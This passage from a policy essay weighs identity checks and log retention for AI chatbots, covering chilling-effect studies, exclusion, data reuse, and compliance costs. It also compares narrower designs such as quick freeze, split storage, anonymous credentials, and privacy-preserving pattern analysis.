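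Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries during 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers rated how likely the terms were to get someone into trouble. Searches for terms rated as risky with the US government fell by about 10 per cent after the Snowden revelations. Penney gives their figure as 5 per cent, perhaps from another version. Outside the US, people also searched less for terms that were merely embarrassing. Google publishes only a relative index, so nobody can convert these percentages into numbers of searches.

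Like the other two studies, Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* measures what people did, but it found very little change. He looked at whether Americans began to protect their privacy or read about it more. Use of Tor, which hides a user's location and browsing, rose by at most 10 per cent, and only for a few weeks. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose by 23 per cent and were back to normal by the second week. Americans showed far more interest in the birth of Prince George. These results are compatible with the other two studies, because avoiding a search takes no effort and installing Tor does. But they suggest that most people soon stopped thinking about surveillance.

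Surveys usually produce larger numbers, especially when they ask people what they would do:

| Survey | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States, 2015 | 22 per cent had changed how they used technology at least somewhat since the Snowden revelations | Behaviour, as people reported it |
| Forsa, Germany, 2008 | One in 13 had at some point avoided the phone or computer because of data retention | Behaviour, as people reported it |
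| Forsa, Germany, 2008 | More than half would not use them to contact counselling services | Stated intention |
| YouGov, nine EU countries | 34 per cent would not phone or email a therapist, marriage counsellor or rehab clinic if they knew of the recording | Stated intention |

The first result comes from Pew Research Center (2015), the two German ones from a Bundestag document, and the last from Patrick Breyer, who opposes retention. *Data Retention Proven to Change Citizen Behavior*, a Slashdot post by G'Quann, gives 11 per cent instead of one in 13. Either way, far fewer Germans said they had changed their behaviour than said they would. The questions differ slightly, since most people don't need a counsellor in a given year, but the stated intentions are probably exaggerated.

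Festic, Buchi and colleagues report that automated data surveillance caused people to censor themselves. Their evidence comes from an experiment with a representative sample, and experiments can show causes more clearly than surveys.

### What people tell chatbots

Many people already tell chatbots private things. PPC Land (2026) reports that in a June 2026 DuckDuckGo survey of 1,944 American adults, 32 per cent of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people close to them. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products, so it has an interest in the subject. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82 per cent of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet many had discussed their health, money or legal problems with ChatGPT. In the interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026),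 almost all participants said they shared more when the chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy.

Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 regular chatbot users in Britain for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, and half said they removed sensitive data from what they entered. In a survey described in *PrivacySIM* (2026), people who ran a model on their own computer reported sharing most kinds of personal data more often than other users. This may be because control makes people more open, but people with more to share may also be more likely to set up their own model.

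*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest sign of what a mandate might do. It draws on interviews with 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, some in states that ban abortion and some in states that allow it. Most of them accepted the privacy risks because the answers were useful, and the main exception was abortion. Eighteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that people worry less about logging in general than about a particular person or authority who might use the log against them.

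Most of the chatbots in these studies don't require proof of identity. Most of the users whom Grosse and Ebert surveyed didn't know that companies could train models on their chats, and people can't be frightened by a log they don't know about. An identity check is much harder to overlook. A woman in Texas who has just photographed her driving licence for a chatbot will probably hesitate to ask it about abortion pills. The chilling effect therefore comes mainly from the link between users' names and their logs, which an identity check makes obvious. When Google began combining users' data across its services in March 2012, searches on sensitive topics fell by an estimated 3 to 7 per cent, even though the government was not involved.

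If retention deters burglars because they fear being caught, as Maennig thinks, the same fear can deter patients and journalists from asking lawful questions. A government can reduce this second effect by strictly limiting who may read the records, provided people believe it will keep to those limits. Supporters of retention can argue that less crime justifies a modest drop in searches. They can also point out that someone who won't ask a chatbot can still ask a doctor or read a book.

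### People who cannot pass the check

The World Bank estimates that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. In 2024, University of Maryland researchers estimated that nearly 21 million adult US citizens had no valid driving licence and that 2.6 million had no government photo identification of any kind. Many others have a valid document that identity-checking software can't read or doesn't accept. Identity checks can shut out all these people, in addition to the honest users they reject by mistake.

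A strict registration deadline can cut off many people. In April 2022, Nigeria blocked outgoing calls from more than 70 million SIM cards that their owners had not linked to a national identity number. Some owners were criminals or had several cards, but most were presumably ordinary people who hadn't managed to register.

Companies may also refuse people who have valid documents. In December 2018, the workplace chat service Slack closed accounts it associated with Iran to comply with US sanctions. Some belonged to people who lived in Canada or the United States and had only visited Iran. Slack apologised and restored accounts it had closed by mistake. It had relied on IP addresses, and a passport check would have been more accurate in some cases. But a passport also shows nationality and place of birth, which gives a cautious company new reasons to refuse someone.

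Banks call this "de-risking", which means dropping a whole class of customers instead of judging each one. Suppose a provider earns $50 a year from a customer whose foreign documents cost $30 to check. If one such customer in 5,000 leads to a $250,000 penalty, the figure in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, the provider's expected cost is

$$30+\frac{250{,}000}{5{,}000}=80\ \text{dollars}.$$

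It loses $30 on each of these customers, so it makes more money by refusing all 5,000, of whom 4,999 have done nothing wrong.

Something similar happened in banking. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the number of active correspondent banks, which make payments on behalf of banks in other countries, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. In 2013, Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to support their families. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network found that two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banks, mostly delays and higher fees, though only about 6 per cent had lost an account.

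Customers often can't find out why a bank dropped them. The Open Dialogue Foundation, a human-rights group founded in Poland, says that leading European banks have closed its accounts since 2018, citing only vague money-laundering concerns, and that it had no way to appeal. It says the closures hindered its support for political prisoners. Laws against money laundering often forbid banks to tell customers about a suspicion, so the banks may have had reasons they couldn't disclose.

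Tighter customer checks were not the only reason banks closed accounts, since many of those accounts were also unprofitable. Losing access to a chatbot is also less serious than losing a bank account, at least while other chatbots are available without a passport. If every large provider had to check identities, a refugee without papers could be limited to models that run on her phone.

The identity check causes almost all of the exclusion. A mandate that required only logs would not exclude anyone for lacking identity documents, but it could exclude organisations with strict confidentiality duties, such as the banks and law firms that rejected Anthropic's retention policy.

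### Records that find new uses

Governments usually introduce data retention to fight terrorism and other serious crimes, but other organizations then ask for the data. Australia's 2015 retention law allowed about 20 law-enforcement and security agencies to request stored metadata. Other bodies could still obtain it under a different law, and telephone companies told a parliamentary inquiry that at least 87 such bodies, including local councils, had asked for it.

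Data retention began in Germany in January 2008, and within the year some states had changed their police laws so that more authorities could request the data for more purposes. That October, the Federal Constitutional Court partly granted a request for tighter temporary limits (*Extended application for a temporary injunction in the matter of "data retention"*, 2008).

EFF's *Submission to the European Commission's Call for Evidence for an Impact Assessment* (2025) collects further cases. In Sweden, rights holders wanted internet providers' address logs for routine copyright disputes, and Tele2 protested by erasing data that identified its customers. French authorities now use retained addresses for much the same purpose. EFF also cites British councils that used a surveillance law meant for serious crime to police littering and dog fouling. This is weaker evidence against log retention,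 because the councils mostly watched people covertly and did not rely on stored records.

EFF describes an Irish case in which a police officer abused the retention system to get her former partner's phone records and kept her job. A chat archive would be even more tempting to a jealous officer or company employee because it would show what the partner had said.

A new use of the records can be legitimate. Someone whose ex-boyfriend is threatening her online may need the same records as a terrorism investigator, and a parliament can openly decide that she should have them. But the public accepted the archive for a different reason. Once the records exist, the government can extend their use with almost no effort, even to offences like dog fouling that would never have justified creating an archive.

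Stored logs can be reused for purposes other than the one they were collected for. Linking them to verified names makes this worse, because a council or a copyright lawyer can then identify the user without investigating. The EU Court of Justice limits such reuse, but Australia has no similar rule.

### Fixed costs and small companies

A petition to the German Bundestag complained that retention was hardest on smaller internet providers. The likely reason is that much of the cost is fixed. If a mandate costs a provider $F$ dollars a year whatever its size, plus $v$ dollars for each user it checks, the cost per user in the first year is

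$$\frac{F}{n}+v.$$

Suppose $F$ is $500,000, enough for a lawyer, a security engineer and an annual audit, and each check costs $1.50. A start-up with 10,000 users would pay $51.50 per user, or 43 per cent of a year's revenue if each user paid $10 a month. A company with 100 million users would pay just over $1.50 per user, but the total would be $150 million, much of it for free users, and the company might stop offering free accounts. People who couldn't afford a subscription would then lose access even if their documents were in order.

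American banks show a similar pattern. In surveys that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysed in 2016, compliance made up about 9 per cent of operating expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, compared with about 3 per cent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. These figures cover all banking rules, not only customer checks. Some customers may also move to the largest companies, as many websites did for a while after the GDPR.

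A start-up can avoid some of the fixed cost by paying a specialist for each identity check. This makes checks fairly cheap for small companies, but it does less to reduce the cost of keeping logs and answering requests for them. It also means that a few specialists hold copies of passports from many companies' users, so one break-in can expose users of many companies.

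## Narrower designs and what each gives up

Legislators can narrow a mandate that covers everyone by limiting whom a provider checks or how long it keeps logs. They can also limit who can connect a log to a name, and sometimes the provider doesn't need the name at all.

### Checking fewer people

Providers can check identities only for customers whose computing use exceeds a threshold, as Egan and Heim proposed, or only for those seeking access to the most dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their cybersecurity programmes. Both designs exempt ordinary users, but they leave investigators without a verified name in most frauds and threats, because the offender neither exceeded the threshold nor applied for special access.

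Capability checks can also exclude the people they are meant to help. A hospital with two IT staff may need to find flaws in its own network, yet fail a review that requires certificates and client references. The AI developer can partly solve this by approving the companies that write or protect the hospital's software, since one company may serve hundreds of hospitals.

A check on a particular capability should probably end once anyone can download an open-weight model that matches it, because the check then mostly burdens honest users.

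### Keeping only flagged chats for longer

Anthropic already deletes most API records after 30 days and keeps flagged content for two years. Suppose a law made this the general pattern, and software flagged one chat in 1,000. At any time, a provider would hold

$$30+0.001\times(730-30)=30.7$$

days' worth of chats, about a sixth of what a six-month mandate would require. Investigators would lose the unflagged chats after a month but keep many of those most likely to matter.

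How many depends on the software. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared flags from Anthropic's classifiers with a separate rating by Claude. The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31 per cent of chats in a group of unrestricted role-plays on sensitive themes, though not all of those chats necessarily broke the rules. The classifiers have presumably improved since 2024, but wrongly flagging a CV is still a privacy problem, because the provider then keeps someone's name, address and career history for two years.

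A careful offender can avoid the flags. A man who wants to poison his wife might ask which garden plants are dangerous to dogs, and the provider would delete that chat on schedule.

Companies now scan chats to enforce their own rules. A law that required flagging would also require scanning everyone's chats, which raises the legal problems of generalised access. Lawmakers could avoid this by only limiting how long companies may keep the chats they choose to flag. They could also require a person to confirm each flag before the longer retention period begins, although an employee would then have to read the chat.

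### Freezing records after a crime

Quick freeze requires no extra storage until something has happened. Mildebrath and González Vidal list how long quick-freeze orders can last by country. Slovenia allows 30 days, which the authorities can extend once to 60. Spain allows 90 days and one extension of the same length, Italy up to six months in total, and Portugal up to a year. Austria, which has no general retention law, allows 12 months.

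Germany's previous government wanted quick freeze to be the main tool, but the coalition collapsed in November 2024, before the cabinet adopted the justice ministry's draft. The Free Democrats, who had run the ministry, then put a similar bill to the Bundestag. The bill covered only traffic data that operators already had for business reasons or would collect later. Investigators would have needed one judicial order to freeze the data and another to "thaw" it. According to *Infopapier Quick Freeze Verfahren* (2024), which explains the ministry's draft, investigators could have requested the first order as soon as they suspected a significant crime, even without a particular suspect. After a stabbing at a railway station, for example, they could have frozen the records of phones nearby and worked out later which ones they needed.

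The present government's bill would make freezing data easier. A prosecutor could order a freeze for up to three months, and a court could add up to three more. The people affected must have some personal or geographical connection to the crime. *Sicherung, Speicherung, Identifizierung* (Teichmann, 2026) calls the bill a combination model rather than a classic quick freeze because it would also require internet providers to store everyone's IP addresses. The preservation power appears to cover telecom traffic data but not the usage data of other digital services, so Germany would probably need another clause to freeze a chatbot's logs.

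A quick-freeze order can't recover data a company has already deleted, and in some countries operators keep traffic data for only days or weeks. EU governments call quick freeze "reactive, not preventive" in the Council of the EU's paper and want it to complement general retention.

Quick freeze should work better for AI services that keep prompts for 30 days. Suppose an extortionist uses an API account from 1 March to 30 April, and the police identify the account on 10 May. The provider still has the prompts from 10 April onward, so a freeze order would preserve the last three weeks of activity.

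Mildebrath and González Vidal also mention "login traps". Police who suspect an account ask the service to record the IP address at the next login, then quickly ask the internet provider whose address it is. This requires no stored history, but it only catches offenders who log in again.

### Splitting names from logs

A verification company could check a user's passport and give the AI provider only a random account number, so that neither company would hold both the user's name and their chats. If a chat contained evidence of a crime, a judge could order the verification company to name the person behind that account number.

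A thief who broke into one company would get either passports or chats without verified names. Encryption can make the separation stronger. Suppose a key $k$ unlocks the list that matches names to account numbers. Software picks a random string $a$ of the same length and calculates

$$b=k\oplus a,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. Each string looks random by itself, but anyone with both can recover the key, because $a\oplus b=k$. If a court holds one string, the companies can't unlock the list without it.

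Anthropic's arrangement with Persona doesn't meet this standard, because Anthropic's staff can open the identity records through Persona's system.

The separation protects metadata much better than prompts. The woman who pasted her employment contract into a chatbot gave the provider her name, and paying by card would also identify her. Investigators would mainly lose time, but an hour can matter if someone is threatening to kill people, so the law would need an emergency procedure, with a judge reviewing each use afterwards.

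### Proving a fact without giving a name

A digital credential can prove that someone is an adult or a licensed researcher without revealing who they are. A 2024 regulation requires every EU country to offer its residents an identity wallet by the end of 2026, in the form of a phone app that can hold official documents and disclose a single fact from them, such as "over 18".

In a strong version, a virologist could use a credential to get help that an AI company gives only to licensed researchers. A national science agency is the issuer, she is the holder, and the AI company is the verifier.

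1. Her phone creates a secret number $s$. The agency checks her passport and her job, then signs a digital statement that whoever has this secret is a licensed researcher. It can sign without seeing $s$.
2. When she applies for an account, the AI company asks for proof that she is licensed and sends a fresh random number. Her answer must include that number, so nobody can record the answer and use it again.
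3. Her phone calculates an account number $n=H(s,\text{company})$, where $H$ is a function that nobody can practically reverse. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she has a valid signed statement and calculated $n$ correctly, but reveals neither her name nor $s$.
4. The company checks the proof against the agency's public key and opens account $n$.

The agency knows who she is but doesn't learn that she opened the account, and the company can't tell which licensed researcher account $n$ belongs to. If she applies to the same company again, her phone produces the same number, so she can't open a second account. At another company she gets a different number, so the two companies can't use their numbers to find customers they share.

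If she loses her phone, the agency cancels the credential. It can publish a list of cancelled credentials and require each new proof to show that hers isn't on it. Or it can issue week-long credentials and stop renewing the lost one. If she misuses the account, the company bans $n$. The agency then has to make sure a replacement phone produces the same $n$, or she could escape the ban by reporting her phone lost.

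The police lose the most under this design. They can learn that a licensed researcher asked for help with a weapon, but neither the company nor the agency can tell them which researcher. A modified version could attach her encrypted name for a judge to unlock, but then she would no longer be anonymous to the state.

The EU wallet offers weaker privacy than this. Its specifications rely mainly on ordinary digital signatures, which contain unique values. A wallet can use each signed credential only once to keep two companies from matching a user, but an issuer and a company could still do so by comparing records. The regulation also says that companies may not refuse a pseudonym unless the law requires them to identify the user, as an identity mandate for AI would.

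In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which prove only that the holder is a real person who doesn't already hold a credential from the same issuer. One fraudster could no longer open 1,000 accounts, and a banned user couldn't easily return. But people who now sell their faces for identity checks could sell these credentials instead, so a company with Alibaba's budget could still buy thousands.

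### Looking for patterns across chats

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, looks for patterns in conversations without showing analysts the individual chats. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few accounts. Another model writes a description of each group, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information.

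Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues found that it reconstructed the mix of topics in nearly 20,000 invented chats with 94 per cent accuracy. When they audited a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts mass-producing keywords to manipulate search engines, although no single request broke the rules. It also helped find several accounts reselling access to Claude. But for this work Anthropic uses a version without the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. A government could use the version with full privacy protection to see that misuse was growing, but the police couldn't use it to identify who was responsible.

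Neither version helps much against a lone offender, because one person asking about a pathogen does not form a visible group the way a spammer's 1,000 accounts do.

The protected version can also leak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical chats and found that an outsider could often learn a targeted person's illness from the group descriptions. This matters more now that Anthropic shares such descriptions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions ran their own studies, with an extra privacy audit. The auditors could not identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an attacker. They want a formal guarantee, a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about any one person, but such guarantees are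 hard to apply to descriptions as detailed as Clio's.

### Comparing the designs

Ansari rates account tracing and access control as "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already uses the underlying technology. Neither this rating nor the readiness column below indicates whether a design would satisfy a regulator.

| Design | Data held | Offender caught | Offender missed | Readiness |
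|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check above a computing threshold | Identity and ownership of a few large customers | Restricted company renting openly | Group with a small server, or a good front company | Technically ready; US chip rules are similar |
| Check for dangerous capabilities | Identity of approved users, usually with logs | Approved user who abuses access | User of an equally capable open-weight model | In use for cybersecurity |
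| Longer storage for flagged chats | All chats briefly, flagged ones for longer | Someone who openly asks for dangerous help | Someone whose questions look harmless | In use |
| Quick freeze | Nothing extra before an order | Repeat offender whom police notice quickly | Offender whose records are gone | Law in many countries |
| Split storage | Names and logs, with different holders | Anyone registered under their real name | User of a borrowed identity | Parts exist; rare in AI services |
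| Anonymous credential | A proven fact and an account number | Child at an age check; banned user trying to return | Qualified user who commits a crime and can't be named | EU wallets due by the end of 2026; stronger versions less mature |
| Protected pattern analysis | Descriptions of groups of chats | None by name; shows that a spam campaign exists | Lone offender | In use at Anthropic |

Several of these designs work well together. A provider could check identities only for dangerous capabilities, keep ordinary chats for 30 days and preserve particular records when the police ask. The man who deleted his chat about poison and became a suspect three months later would still escape conviction unless there was enough other evidence, because the chat would already be gone.

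### Objections from both sides

Police organizations worry most about cases like his. BDK, a German detectives' union, supports three months of compulsory IP storage and says that data protection must not become structural protection for offenders. Bavaria's interior minister doesn't consider quick freeze a workable alternative. Their argument is stronger for fraud and other crimes that victims notice late than for threats that someone reports the same day.

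EDRi, by contrast, thinks that the data companies already keep, together with the EU's new cross-border orders, give the police enough. Privacy groups also fear that a narrow power will later be widened, and the German bill gives some support to that fear. Before the Bundestag voted on it, the federal states asked to let their domestic intelligence agencies use preservation orders too. The Bundesregierung (2026) refused in July, pointing out that the bill doesn't give federal intelligence agencies this power either.

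### Safeguards for any design

Under the German bill, a prosecutor can freeze traffic data without a judge's order but normally needs one to read them. The order must explain why the measure is necessary in that case. The authorities must notify people whose data they obtain, though they may delay doing so. They don't have to notify people whose data they froze but never read. For AI logs, a judge should also limit the search to particular accounts and dates, because a year of someone's chats will contain far more than the evidence relevant to one case.

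The bill would add the number of preservation orders to Germany's published surveillance statistics. This would show how often the authorities use the power but not whether it helps. Figures on how many frozen records investigators later read, and how many of those led to a charge, would be more useful. If investigators read only one in 50, the authorities are probably freezing too much.

Deletion duties need precise wording. Bitkom, a German technology industry association, supports storing IP addresses in principle but expects the bill's three-month retention period to become much longer in practice. A law for AI providers should say when the period starts, whether it covers backups, and what happens to a copy that the police have frozen but decide not to read.

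Expiry dates force a new decision, but France's yearly renewals of general retention show that they don't guarantee a serious review. The US Congress repeatedly extended Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency used to collect phone records in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it, and let the section lapse in 2020. Much of the pressure for change came from Snowden's leak, so an expiry clause would work better if the law also required the government to publish evidence of the results before each vote.
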